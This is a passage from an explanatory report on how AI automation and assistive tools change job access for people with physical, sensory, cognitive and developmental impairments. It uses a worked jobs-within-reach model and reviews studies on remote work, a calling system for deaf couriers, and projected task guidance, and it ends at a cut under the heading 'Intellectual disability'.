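A better measure counts the jobs whose requirements a particular person meets. For each job, compare every ability it requires with the abilities the person has, including any accommodation. The job is within reach only if the person meets all the requirements. Then add up the jobs:

jobs within reach = sum over occupations of (number of jobs × M)

M is 1 if the person meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. This restates the idea of the dominant cooperative scheme as arithmetic. Accommodations such as the programmer's voice control raise the total.

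The all-or-nothing rule means that AI can remove jobs more easily than it can open them to people who were excluded. Partial automation can be enough to eliminate positions. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work in a payroll office, the firm might need far fewer clerks. But a job requirement usually keeps excluding people until software or a colleague takes over all of it. If AI could do nine-tenths of a care aide's reading and record-keeping, but the aide still had to judge whether a client's confusion was new, a man who couldn't make that judgment still couldn't do the job.

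This example uses invented numbers. In an economy with 100 jobs, AI eliminates half the desk jobs and half the light jobs (those that need little physical or cognitive ability). It also removes the cognitive requirement from half the mixed jobs, turning them into manual jobs.

| Kind of job | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Desk (cognitive ability only) | 40 | 20 |
| Manual (physical ability only) | 30 | 40 |
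| Mixed (both) | 20 | 10 |
| Light (little of either) | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

A person with only a physical limit can do the desk and light jobs, so the number of jobs they can do falls from 50 to 25. A person with only a cognitive limit can do the manual and light jobs, and their number rises from 40 to 45. Someone with both limits can do only the light jobs, which fall from 10 to 5. A person with neither limit can do every job, and the total falls from 100 to 75.

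The person with a cognitive limit gained ten mixed jobs that became easier and lost five light jobs that disappeared, for a net gain of five. If AI had made no job easier, this person would have gone from 40 jobs to 35. With half the light jobs gone, this person gains only if AI removes the cognitive requirement from more than a quarter of the mixed jobs. If work with AI tools instead requires people to check and correct the output, some manual jobs could become mixed, and this person's total would fall further.

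The loss for the person with a physical limit is harder to avoid. Even if remote-controlled machines removed the physical requirement from all ten remaining mixed jobs, the total would rise only to 35, well below the original 50. But the loss depends on AI reducing desk employment. If cheaper software raised demand enough for desk jobs to grow by a tenth, while half the light jobs still disappeared, the total would be 49.

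### Competition from displaced workers

Other people already hold the 45 jobs the jobseeker can do, including the ten that became easier. The jobseeker needs an opening, and the number of other people who want it matters as much as the number of openings.

Suppose one job in ten falls vacant each year. The person with a cognitive limit could apply for four openings a year before AI and can apply for 4.5 afterward. If eight people applied before AI and employers chose among them at random, each had a 50% chance of a job. One more applicant cancels the gain, because 4.5 openings among nine people is again a 50% chance. If five of the 25 workers who lost their jobs join the original eight applicants, the chance falls to about 35%.

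Employers don't choose at random. If they always preferred the five former office workers, they would fill every opening with them, and the person with a cognitive limit would have no chance. To restore a 50% chance with 13 applicants and random hiring, 65 jobs would have to be within reach, not 45.

History suggests that some displaced office workers would apply for manual jobs. When computers eliminated secretarial jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, many women went to college and found better work. Women without degrees moved into retail, hospitality and healthcare, where jobs are often physically demanding and poorly paid, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer article. Researchers at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, expect clerks and customer service agents to have more trouble adapting to a job loss than programmers or lawyers. New competition for warehouse jobs is therefore more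 likely to come from former payroll clerks than from former programmers.

Other displaced workers will stay in offices. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call center workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some people are too old or unfit for manual work, or won't do it for the wages offered. New jobs may also appear. People who spend less on accounting or legal advice may spend more on restaurants and home repairs, and if that raises demand for manual work enough, everyone who wants a manual job could find one.

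Competition affects the programmer more predictably. In the example, the openings within her reach fall from five a year to 2.5. If ten people were applying for them before, each applicant's chance falls from 50% to 25% even with no new applicants, and to 12.5% if ten displaced workers also apply. She would gain a little if some of her former colleagues gave up on desk work and applied elsewhere. If firms shrink by not replacing people who leave, openings will fall by a larger share than jobs do.

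### Wages

Changes in pay could reduce some of these losses and worsen others. When more people want manual work, employers can fill jobs at lower wages, so a cleaner with an intellectual disability could keep his job but become poorer. Employers who already pay the legal minimum can't lower wages, so they may raise their hiring standards instead. The extra competition would then mainly cause unemployment among the applicants employers like least.

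Wages for manual work could also rise. If AI makes services cheap when they involve only information, the part of many other services that people still do will be physical, and customers may pay more for it. Whether wages rise depends on whether demand for manual work grows faster than the number of people who turn to it. Higher wages would not help people who cannot get hired.

Desk workers could keep some of the threatened jobs by accepting less pay, so desk employment need not halve. But no firm will pay much more for a person than for software that does the same work as well, and that may be too little to live on. Workers who do things that AI can't may earn more as their tools improve. Average office pay could therefore rise while the number of office workers falls, and a disabled programmer who kept her job might do very well. Average pay among disabled workers would then look encouraging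 even if many had lost their jobs.

### If robots become capable

In the example, robots become able to do manual work some years later. They eliminate half of the 40 manual jobs that exist after AI and remove the physical requirement from half of the ten mixed jobs, perhaps because a person can now supervise a machine that does the lifting. Desk jobs rise to 25, manual jobs fall to 20, and five mixed and five light jobs remain.

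| Jobs within reach of a person with | Before AI | After AI | After AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 75 | 55 |
| A physical limit | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| A cognitive limit | 40 | 45 | 25 |
| Both limits | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The person with a cognitive limit can now do fewer jobs than at the start, while the person with a physical limit has recovered slightly. They can do 55% and 45% of the remaining jobs, close to the 50% and 40% they began with, but far fewer jobs remain for anyone. Disadvantage is therefore redistributed lastingly only if robots continue to lag behind the automation of cognitive work. If robots catch up in ten years, most of the redistribution will end then.

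People with physical limits lose out even with competition for jobs and the arrival of robots, as long as AI reduces desk employment overall. The gain for people with cognitive limits is much less secure, because it requires AI to take over entire cognitive requirements rather than parts of them, and even then a few displaced clerks or a capable robot can cancel it. People with both kinds of limit lose out as long as AI eliminates light jobs faster than new ones appear. They gain nothing when only the cognitive or only the physical requirement is removed from a job such as electrician or care aide, because the other requirement still excludes them.

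## People with physical and sensory impairments

In the example with 100 jobs, AI halved the number of jobs open to a person whose physical limit ruled out all manual work. The programmer with quadriplegia is in that position, but a deaf carpenter and a wheelchair user who repairs phones are not. AI also lets some people with physical and sensory impairments do jobs they could not do before, so whether a person gains or loses depends on the impairment.

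### The accessible-work argument

*AI and the Disappearance of Accessible Work* (2025), a British paper, argues that generative AI is eliminating the creative, administrative and technical desk jobs that disabled people disproportionately rely on. Most debate about AI and disability discrimination has been about recruitment software that unfairly rejects disabled applicants, but fair recruitment does little to help them if the jobs they would apply for no longer exist.

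For people with physical impairments, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many of them can do desk jobs but not manual jobs.
2. AI is replacing people in desk jobs.
3. The jobs that remain require physical abilities that they lack.
4. Therefore AI will leave them with less work that they can do.

Disabled people as a whole are less likely than others to have professional office jobs, according to *Digital assistive technologies (digital AT)* by the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, and in the United States desk work employs a slightly smaller share of disabled workers than of others. But how much people rely on a job also depends on what other work they could do. Most people in the New Jersey survey who worked after a spinal cord injury had desk jobs. The claim about reliance therefore applies to people with severe physical impairments but not to disabled people in general.

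### What remote work did for disabled workers

The spread of remote work is the best evidence that desk jobs suit people with physical and sensory impairments. During the pandemic, many employees did their desk jobs from home. Their tasks stayed much the same, but they no longer had to commute or get into inaccessible buildings.

In *Work from Home and Disability Employment*, Bloom, Dahl and Rooth (2026) compared 86 American occupations. They tested whether the number of full-time workers with a physical disability grew more in occupations where home working had spread more, comparing 2018–2019 with the two years from July 2022. They counted every limitation in the survey except the cognitive one as a physical disability, including blindness and deafness. They left out people with cognitive difficulties because that group had grown quickly since the pandemic, and its new members may have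 been more employable than the existing ones.

Remote work might have spread because disabled workers asked for it, so Bloom and colleagues measured remote work only among non-disabled workers. They also adjusted for the growth of non-disabled employment in each occupation, since employers short of staff may hire disabled people they would otherwise pass over.

Each additional percentage point of home working raised full-time employment of disabled people by about 1.0%. Home working rose by an average of 9 points, which implies a gain of about 9%, or two-thirds of the actual 13.5% increase. About 2.5 million disabled people worked full-time before the pandemic, so the gain is roughly 230,000 jobs. An alternative estimate, based only on the rise in home working predictable from the nature of each occupation, is 1.3% per point.

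The study also gives estimates for smaller groups. The ranges here are 95% confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Group | Change in full-time employment per point of home working | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All with a physical or sensory limitation | +1.0% | +0.4 to +1.7 |
| Only walking, self-care or errands | +0.9% | −0.1 to +1.9 |
| Only hearing or seeing | +1.3% | +0.4 to +2.1 |
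| Men | +0.4% | −0.6 to +1.5 |
| Women | −0.9% | −3.1 to +1.4 |

The estimated gain is higher for people with sensory limitations than for people who have trouble walking, but the difference is well within the margin of error. If inaccessible workplaces were the main obstacle, people who have trouble walking should have gained the most. However, blind people have as much reason as wheelchair users to avoid a commute, because they can't drive.

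The estimates for men and women are both lower than the estimate for the whole group, although the overall effect would normally lie between them. This may be chance, since there are few workers and both ranges are wide, but it makes the main result less secure than its own range suggests. The effect on full-time and part-time employment together is also smaller, at 0.6%, and just misses the usual standard of significance.

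The estimate of 230,000 jobs assumes that disabled workers rarely change occupation. If a shop assistant with arthritis took a remote job but would otherwise have stayed in the shop, the number of disabled workers would fall in the shop occupation and rise in the remote one. The comparison would then show faster growth in remote occupations, although no additional person had found work. Siyan Liu and Laura Quinby, in a 2024 brief for the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, found that some older disabled people switched jobs as an alternative to leaving work. In that case, the remote job kept an additional person employed.

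Liu and Quinby also found that nearly all the employment gain among older disabled people after the pandemic was in occupations that people can do remotely, even after adjusting for other factors. *Remote Work And Disability* (2024), a blog post that quotes their summary, adds that remote work does not help blue-collar workers.

Remote work seems to matter most to people with severe impairments. In a 2023 survey, 14,314 Americans aged 40 and over reported how far their health limited them in ten activities, such as climbing stairs or carrying groceries. Among those whose current or latest job had to be done on site, 80% of people with no limits were working or looking for work, compared with 20% of those with the most severe limits. Among those whose job could be done from home, the shares were 95% and 90%. Jobs that can be done from home usually require more education, which would help people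 stay employed anyway, but education is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Disabled workers' hourly wages in occupations with a lot of home working fell by about 4% relative to what one would expect from wage changes among other workers and in other occupations. If employers had simply become keener to hire disabled people, wages should have risen. Bloom and colleagues conclude that employment rose mainly because remote work brought more disabled people into the market for these jobs.

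### How exposed the remote jobs are

Jobs in which workers receive materials and return results through a computer are easy to do from home, but they are also easier for AI to do. Home working rose by 36 percentage points in computer occupations, compared with four points among teachers, and the study implies that this increase raised disabled people's full-time employment in computing by as much as 36%. Programming and computer use are also at the more exposed end of Ogut and Yin's scale.

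A 36% gain would disappear if firms later cut computing jobs by a little over a quarter and disabled workers lost jobs at the same rate as their colleagues. The study's employment data show that remote jobs were good for disabled workers. But the data end in June 2024, when AI could do much less programming than it can now, so they don't show whether those jobs will last.

Jobs that can be done remotely and jobs exposed to automation overlap largely but not completely. A therapist can see patients by video, but many patients will still want a human therapist. A receptionist has to be in the building, though software may take over most of the work. The accessible-work argument is strongest for jobs that are both remote and easy to automate, such as routine programming, bookkeeping and online customer service.

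### Tools that bring jobs within reach

AI can also lower barriers in the jobs that remain. A deaf employee can read automatic captions in a meeting where she once needed a human captioner. Software can describe a photograph or a chart to a blind colleague, and someone who can't use her hands can dictate, or move a cursor with her eyes. If such a tool removes the last obstacle to a job, a person who couldn't do that job before now can.

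Many disabled people already depend on such tools. In a survey of 850 disabled people in Britain for the Royal Society, 62% used digital assistive technology, defined broadly enough to include ordinary apps. Of these, 53% said that without it they could not live as they did or that daily life would be significantly harder. But disabled people are almost three times as likely as others to have no computer or internet connection at home, and many disabled workers pay for their own tools.

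Employers may also overestimate how well a tool works. Paul Meyer, a recruiter who used automatic captions, said in Financial Times reporting carried by the Pulitzer Center that his company thought the captions were perfect and could not understand why he was missing so much. If an employer stops paying for an interpreter because of a bad tool, the employee can be worse off than with no tool.

Some tools help with one impairment but require an ability that another impairment affects. DeVries, Okosi and colleagues note in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) that voice assistants often fail to understand deaf people's speech. A stroke or cerebral palsy can affect both the hands and the voice, so people who would benefit greatly from voice control may be unable to use it.

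### The courier study

The most detailed evidence that an AI tool can raise disabled workers' pay comes from food delivery in China. In *Empowering Inclusive Work*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) studied deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers on one of the country's largest delivery platforms. Yanyou Chen, who spent several days working alongside couriers, found that they had little trouble collecting food from restaurants, because the procedure was standardized. Delivering it was harder, because many customers live in gated apartment complexes, where a courier may have to phone for directions or an entry code. Some customers also wanted a call instead of a knock and gave a bad rating if they didn't get one, and the platform fined couriers for bad ratings.

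In mid-2022 the platform introduced a system that phones customers on behalf of couriers with hearing impairments. The courier picks a standard message or writes one, such as a request for the entry code. In a natural-sounding voice, the system explains that the courier has a hearing impairment and delivers the message.

Chen and colleagues compared how deaf and hearing couriers' performance changed after the system arrived. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in demand for takeout. Chen and Hoffman told the Hoover Institution (2026) that the system closed about three-quarters of the gap in speed at the final stage, two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings and the whole gap in seriously late deliveries. The deaf couriers also worked even longer hours and became even less likely to quit.

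Sources differ on how much the system narrowed the pay gap. Jamison (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities*, reports that the gap shrank from 8% to 3%, a reduction of more than 60%. The study's abstract, from March 2026, puts the reduction at one-third. In the Hoover interview that June, the researchers said the original gap in hourly pay was 10%, so the system reduced it to a little under 7%. Jamison may have used an earlier draft or a different measure of pay, but the researchers' figures are the better guide.

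The effects were concentrated among couriers with profound hearing loss, who cannot hear even shouted speech and who made up about half of the deaf group. This makes it more likely that the system caused the improvement, because an unrelated change in the delivery business would probably not have helped them most. A rival platform soon introduced a similar system, and the results hold for the period when both had one, so the couriers did not gain merely by taking business from competitors.

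The study shows that AI can remove a barrier in manual work, a possibility the accessible-work argument leaves out. The couriers could already ride a scooter through traffic and carry food upstairs, which is hard to automate, and had trouble only with the phone call. Because the study followed people who were already couriers, it does not show how many unemployed deaf people found work because of the system.

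### When everyone has the tools

In *Enabling Dilemma of AI for Disabled Individuals*, Naraghi, Nierling and Wölfel doubt that such tools will generally improve disabled people's position. They argue that AI helps non-disabled people too and that society then expects more of everyone, so a disabled person could do more than before and still fall further behind. They add that it may be misleading to call AI an enabling technology if it leaves the gap between disabled and non-disabled people as wide as it was.

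Their evidence is a close reading of 48 web documents about AI and disability, which one person coded. The documents can show what people worry about, but not whether disabled workers have fallen behind. The deaf couriers did not fall behind, because the calling system did not help hearing couriers, who could already use the phone.

Even tools that everybody uses can narrow the gap in speed between people with physical impairments and their colleagues. Suppose a programming task takes four hours of thought and, for most programmers, four hours of typing. A programmer with quadriplegia needs 12 hours to enter the same code by voice, so she takes 16 hours in total and her colleagues take eight. If AI writes out the code for everyone, they all take four hours. If AI instead does the thinking and people still enter the code, she takes 12 hours and her colleagues take four. She is faster than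 before, but her speed relative to theirs falls from a half to a third.

A tool that everyone uses helps a disabled worker's relative position if it takes over the part of the job that the impairment slows down. It harms that position if it takes over the parts that the impairment doesn't slow down, or if the worker can't operate it. An AI system that reads charts aloud might help a blind analyst catch up with her colleagues, while one that produces more charts for them to look at would put her further behind.

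Relative speed matters less to someone who previously couldn't do the job at all. A blind man who can now read handwritten orders well enough to run a mail-order business has gained an income, even if sighted owners have gained more.

### Wheelchair users

A wheelchair user with good use of her arms and hands can already operate a computer, so most assistive AI adds little. She can also do some manual work sitting down, such as repairing electronics or altering clothes, so she doesn't depend entirely on desk jobs. But most manual jobs involve standing, climbing or carrying, and many are in places that a wheelchair can't enter. Wheelchair users will probably lose more from the automation of desk jobs than they gain from new tools.

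There is fairly good evidence that desk jobs matter to wheelchair users. The New Jersey survey included people with paraplegia, and the remote-work estimate for people whose only difficulties are with walking, self-care or errands also supports this, though the true effect could be zero. The number of these desk jobs that AI will eliminate is much less certain.

Robots might eventually help if people could operate them from a chair. A wheelchair user could then do the work of a forklift driver or crane operator from an office or from home.

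### People with limited use of their hands

Both mechanisms are stronger for people who can't use their hands. They can do almost no manual work, even seated, so they rely on desk jobs more than anyone else. They also have more to gain from software that turns a spoken request into a finished document or program, because entering text was often the slowest part of their work.

The programmer may therefore become more competitive just as her occupation shrinks. No tool will help her if the openings disappear altogether. If they fall by half, her chance of getting each one has to double for her to be as likely to find work as before. An excellent tool could double that chance for someone whose slow typing had put employers off, but not for someone who already worked nearly as fast as her colleagues.

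Job loss is likely to be the main effect on this group, but there is little evidence. Neither the main American surveys nor the study of remote work distinguishes this group from people with conditions such as bad knees. The best data are still those from 1994 on spinal cord injuries.

These workers also depend on what companies choose to build. Hoffman told the Hoover Institution that the calling system was profitable partly because hearing loss is common, and that firms might have less reason to develop tools for rarer impairments. Dictation is profitable because millions of people without impairments also want it, while eye control has a smaller market.

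### Self-driving cars

Working from home removes the commute, but most manual jobs and many desk jobs still require one. As Bloom and colleagues point out, people with visual or physical impairments often can't drive or use public transit, so they pay for taxis or depend on relatives. If a taxi costs $20 each way, commuting five days a week for 48 weeks costs $9,600 a year, almost a third of the pre-tax earnings from a full-time job at $16 an hour.

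A self-driving taxi could make such a job worth taking if it were much cheaper than an ordinary taxi or served places where taxis are scarce. The remote-work results suggest that commuting keeps a substantial number of disabled people out of work. They do not show how many, because working from home also gives people control over their desk, bathroom, lighting and hours, which a self-driving taxi would not.

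Blind people have the most to gain from self-driving cars. They can usually walk to a car and get in, if it stops where they can find it. A wheelchair user may need a vehicle with a ramp and someone to secure the chair, which human drivers now do. Removing the driver could make rides cheaper but harder for wheelchair users to take. Many wheelchair users can already drive with hand controls, but people with quadriplegia often cannot.

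Self-driving vehicles might make it easier for blind people to get to work, but they would also eliminate jobs that other disabled people hold. In the United States, disabled workers are slightly more likely than others to work in transportation and material moving. Driving suits some people who can't stand for long. Deaf people can also drive for a living, and American ride-hailing apps notify passengers when their driver is deaf or hard of hearing.

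### Blind people

Much manual work and all ordinary driving jobs depend on sight, although blind people can do more manual work than employers tend to assume, as Ford's blind gauge sorters showed. Desk work has been more open to blind people since screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud, made computers usable without sight. The loss of desk jobs is therefore a serious threat to them.

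AI also removes barriers that screen readers left in place. A screen reader can read text, but it cannot interpret a photograph, scanned form or chart that has no written description. Software that describes images can do this, and it can also read a label on a shelf or find the right door, so it could make some work outside offices accessible to screen-reader users. The Royal Society notes that screen readers do not always work with mainstream video-meeting software. An AI system that could operate such programs for the user would also help.

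Blind people often can't check these tools' output directly. A sighted accountant who suspects that the software has misread a figure can look at the receipt, but a blind accountant may have to ask a colleague or run a second program. If the employer expects every figure to be right, checking could use up much of the time the tools save.

It is unclear which mechanism will dominate for blind people. If AI mostly helps office workers instead of replacing them, blind workers could gain more than most. If it eliminates a large share of desk jobs, image description is unlikely to open enough other work to make up for the loss. The remote-work study found a clear gain for people with sensory limitations but did not separate blind people from deaf people, who face different obstacles. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Working with the Machine* (2026) looks more directly at how AI affects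 accommodations, and surveys of blind workers can show which tools they use. Neither can show how many jobs the tools create.

### Deaf people

The argument that AI will eliminate the jobs most accessible to disabled people applies least well to deaf people. They can lift, climb, drive and use tools, so they are physically able to do most of the manual jobs that remain after AI automation. The barrier is usually communication with customers, supervisors and colleagues, and AI is good at converting between speech and text. When chatbots take over phone work, many deaf people lose little because those jobs were already closed to them.

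The benefit from new tools will therefore probably outweigh the loss of desk jobs. The courier study is better evidence than exists for any other group because it measured how a real tool affected pay. But it covers one job in one country, and the system only had to deliver short messages. Conveying a warning that a site foreman shouts over machinery is harder, and a roofer with both hands full can't use captions on a phone. Many people who grew up signing read English as a second language, so captions may serve them less well than an interpreter.

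Vu and Yin estimated that people with sensory limitations lost the most from industrial robots, although the evidence for that ranking was weak. If AI makes manual work easier for deaf people and many turn to it, they will be more exposed when robots become able to do it.

### People with chronic pain or fatigue

A person with chronic pain or fatigue may be able to do almost any task for an hour but almost none for eight hours. The jobs-within-reach model represents such people poorly because it accounts for whether they can meet a requirement but not for how long. Most manual jobs require sustained effort at set times. Desk jobs are easier to interrupt, and according to the Royal Society, remote work benefits people with fluctuating conditions by giving them control over their hours and surroundings.

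Some people with physical or sensory impairments need more than remote work. The AI-empowered project, a British research project on disabled people's work, told Parliament that employers offer flexibility unevenly and focus too narrowly on remote and hybrid work. Someone whose fatigue is worst in the morning needs a later start more than they need to work from home.

AI can reduce the hours a task takes, though it can't relieve the pain that limits how long some people can work. Suppose a translator can work only 20 hours a week because of pain, and software halves the time she needs per page. If clients pay by the page and the price holds, she can earn a full-time income. But other translators will also work twice as fast, so the price per page will probably fall. An employer who requires 40 hours a week won't hire her, however much she produces in 20.

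For people with pain or fatigue, the loss of desk jobs is likely to matter more than the help from AI tools, unless employers start to pay for output instead of hours. The evidence is poor, because none of the six American survey questions covers pain or fatigue. A person with either might report difficulty walking, concentrating or running errands, or no difficulty at all. The remote-work study found gains only in full-time employment, which a need for flexible hours may not explain. Saving the energy they had spent on commuting may have let people move from part-time to full-time work.

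## People with cognitive, developmental and psychiatric impairments

People who find it hard to read, plan or remember have usually had to rely on someone else for help at work, such as a relative, a colleague or a paid job coach. AI can now provide some of that help at any hour for very little money. If it provides enough, limited reasoning ability could reduce a person's work and income less than it does today.

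Employers might want more people for jobs that need little abstract reasoning. Software might also do the reading, planning or writing that a job requires, or guide a worker through a physical task one step at a time. These changes would help different people, and would leave some worse off. For example, the same technology could help a man with an intellectual disability keep his job and replace an autistic programmer.

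### Demand for jobs that need less reasoning

A shift toward manual work helps the warehouse worker only if the number of manual jobs grows, not just their share of all jobs.

Many people would take such jobs. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (Curry, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Americans with intellectual or developmental disabilities who use state services. Only 17% have a paid job in the community, and 45% of the rest want one, which is more than two people for every one who has a job.

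Some of the simplest jobs were in offices. Sinkew (2026), a disabled resident of Vermont, writes in *Disabled workers deserve an equal shot at jobs* that filing, copying and shredding paper used to give some disabled people work, but that computers and machines now do much of it. AI could eliminate more jobs like these. Vu and Yin found no clear effect of industrial robots on people with cognitive limitations, but those robots rarely did office work.

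### Help with reading, writing and planning

Two studies found that AI helped weaker workers most. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. The quality of the ChatGPT users' work rose by 0.45 standard deviations and the time they took fell by 0.83, with the largest gains among those who had done worst without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. On average, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more, while the most experienced barely improved.

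Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested people with a wider range of education. They showed 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to use several sources to work out what had gone wrong in a business, then reply with a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant.

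Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a college-level course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education. AI raised the scores of the more educated group by 0.834 and those of the less educated group by 1.242, which left a gap of

0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 ≈ 0.14.

AI therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap. Everyone then answered further questions without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, but the education gap partly returned, so the assistant had made up for missing education mainly while people were using it.

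These results may not apply to people with intellectual disabilities. Everyone in the less educated group had finished high school, and employers had already chosen to hire the novice support agents. Doctors usually diagnose an intellectual disability only in people who score about two standard deviations or more below average on an intelligence test. An AI assistant can improve a poor draft, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't understand what a supervisor is asking for. The benefit may therefore grow as ability falls, until a person can no longer use the tool, and then shrink. Experiments on professionals would show only the first part of this pattern.

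Some results suggest that the benefit does shrink, even within fairly able groups. Cruces and colleagues describe an experiment in Kenya where AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and harmed those who were doing badly. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants studied a technical subject with or without AI. Those who were good at questioning the AI and checking its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, but more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex.

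In the Argentinian experiment, people who relied heavily on the assistant did well even if they made little effort themselves. An assistant that can do nearly all of a task could help someone who can do little of it alone, but an employer could also give the task to the assistant and hire nobody. Help with reading and writing is more likely to get someone hired when the job also includes work that the software can't do. For example, a man who washes and dresses patients well but can't write up their charts might become employable as a care aide, though he would be less likely to become employable as a clerk.

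### Step-by-step guidance for physical tasks

Researchers have tested systems that guide people with intellectual disabilities through physical tasks, mostly in sheltered workshops, which employ disabled people apart from the ordinary labor market. *Using In-Situ Projection to Support Cognitively Impaired Workers at the Workplace* (Funk, Mayer and Schmidt, 2015) describes a system with a projector and a depth camera mounted above a workbench. The projector shines a green light on the box that holds the next part, then outlines where the part belongs. When the camera detects that the worker has done the step correctly, the projector shows the next one.

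Fifteen workers with cognitive disabilities built Duplo models with this system and with pictures on a screen.

| Bricks in model | Seconds per brick: pictures | Seconds per brick: projection | Errors per brick: pictures | Errors per brick: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.98 | 6.74 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 11.61 | 7.20 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 48 | 14.21 | 7.40 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The largest model took workers more than 11 minutes with pictures, and they made about 12 errors. With projection, it took them about six minutes and they made one error. Task length hardly affected their speed or accuracy with projection, presumably because they had to follow only one step at a time. Jobs at a factory run by the same workshop averaged only about five steps, so this kind of guidance could let people make more complicated products. But the test took about an hour and involved no tools, so it doesn't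 show how workers would do after months on a real product.

The camera's error check seems to be important. *Manual assembly learning, disability, and instructions* (2023) reviews two trials by Oliver Korn and colleagues that used projection without detecting errors. Workers were 6 to 8% faster, but their error rates rose by about six percentage points.

The same paper reports a new experiment with 24 workers at a Dutch sheltered workplace, who assembled a 17-part adjuster for a child's car seat. The first adjuster took about 15 minutes with projection and 20 with paper instructions, although this difference could be due to chance. After about six repetitions, workers took roughly five minutes with either. Projection may therefore help mainly with learning a new task. However, the comparison of later speeds left out five of the eight workers with cognitive disabilities because they had finished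 too few adjusters, so it provides little evidence about the slowest learners, who might have needed the guidance for longer.

*Helping or Hindering* (2024) tested a task much closer to the warehouse worker's job. Seven adults with mild to moderate intellectual or developmental disabilities collected groceries from the shelves of a mock warehouse. They used paper lists in one two-hour session and a tablet on their cart in the other. The tablet showed them where to go, displayed a photograph of the item and checked its barcode.

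The tablet cut errors from an average of 14.3 per session to 0.6, but the number of correctly picked items also fell, from 227 to 131. Leaving aside any savings on job coaches, an employer would gain on these averages only if avoiding one error was worth more than about seven correctly picked items. One participant made 66 of the 100 errors with paper lists, so most participants had much less room to improve.

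The tablet helped the two slowest workers and slowed down the others, who had to wait for its prompts. The researchers' fitted line is

change in items picked = 97 − 0.852 × items picked with paper.

According to this formula, someone who picks 60 items with paper would gain about 46, someone who picks 350 would lose about 201, and the break-even point is about 114. With seven people, some of this pattern may be chance, since a person who had an unusually good day with paper would probably have done worse next time anyway. Still, guidance that lets workers skip ahead would probably be more useful than guidance that makes everyone follow each step.

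Only one of these projects led directly to ordinary jobs. A Dutch company that provides mobile dental care was short of qualified assistants, who spent part of their time restocking treatment kits. Wilschut, Könemann and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Support Technology*, used projection to teach sheltered workers this task. Of the 21 who started, 14 finished the 8-to-10-week pilot, and 11 of those worked at a good pace. Nine could eventually work briefly without the projector. The dental company took on two of them, on secondment from the workshop.

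The pilot had no comparison group, so some of these workers might have learned the task just as well from a good supervisor. The pilot does show how demand and guidance can work together. The company separated a simple task from a skilled job because it couldn't find enough skilled people. If AI leaves many qualified people out of work, employers will have less reason to separate tasks this way.

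Kostolani, Ploss and Schlund (2025), in *The Bias of “Instructional Systems for the Disabled”*, are more skeptical after two years of work with projected instructions in a Viennese woodworking shop. They found that productivity gains fell short of what was promised and that most workers wanted a clear explanation of a complex task rather than orders for each step. But most of these woodworkers had hearing impairments, and many had full vocational qualifications, so their experience is a poor guide to what someone who can't remember five steps would want.

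Newer AI could make guidance easier to set up and more flexible. Setting up Funk and colleagues' system for a new product took about three times as long as assembling the product once, and someone had to demonstrate every step. A model that understands video and speech might work out the steps itself and answer questions about them. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) describes glasses that observe the wearer's surroundings and give instructions while leaving both hands free. It also warns of overconfident guidance and too many interruptions.

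Projection-based guidance systems and industrial robots both work best when every part has a fixed place and a camera can confirm each step. A job that this guidance opens to someone with an intellectual disability may therefore be among the next that a robot can do.

### Why better performance may not lead to a job

The German workshop's supervisors rated each worker's output as a percentage of what a worker without disabilities would produce. If guidance nearly doubled speed, as it did with the 48-brick model, a worker rated at 35% would reach about 67%, and one rated at 10% would reach 19%. An employer who pays everyone the same wage would still prefer a faster applicant. Sinkew writes that disabled applicants already keep hearing, "We found someone more qualified." Many of the faster applicants may be displaced office workers.

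Using AI well also requires judgment. Suppose software reads a delivery note aloud to the warehouse worker but gets the shelf number wrong. The worker might not notice that he is putting cleaning fluid with the flour, though a colleague might. Employers will need either very reliable software or a second worker to check his work, which costs money. Too many false alarms also cause problems. In the mock warehouse, participants began to distrust the tablet after it rejected correct items.

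The jobs that remain may also demand more social skill. Curry and colleagues interviewed 11 relatives and professionals who support autistic workers and workers with intellectual or developmental disabilities. Employers often left rules unstated until a worker had broken one. The interviewees wanted tools that would give workers discreet cues at such moments, but employers could also use these tools to monitor workers continuously. Cafés, hospitals and building sites are also noisy, and plans there change often. Having software explain a change of plan doesn't make it less upsetting.

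Many people have both cognitive and physical impairments. The mock-warehouse trial accepted only people who could lift 15 pounds, had normal or corrected sight and hearing, and could read the item names. Many people with intellectual disabilities do not meet these conditions. Technology can still help some people with several impairments. In a 2013 trial by Giulio Lancioni and colleagues, two people who were blind and had profound intellectual disabilities assembled trolley wheels faster with automatic prompts than with spoken help alone. *Enabling People With Intellectual and Sensory Disabilities to Trigger a Tablet's Delivery* (Lancioni, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a tablet that gives the next instruction when the user walks up to it. Such devices could help people do more for themselves but are unlikely to make many of them competitive for ordinary jobs.

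### Intellectual disability

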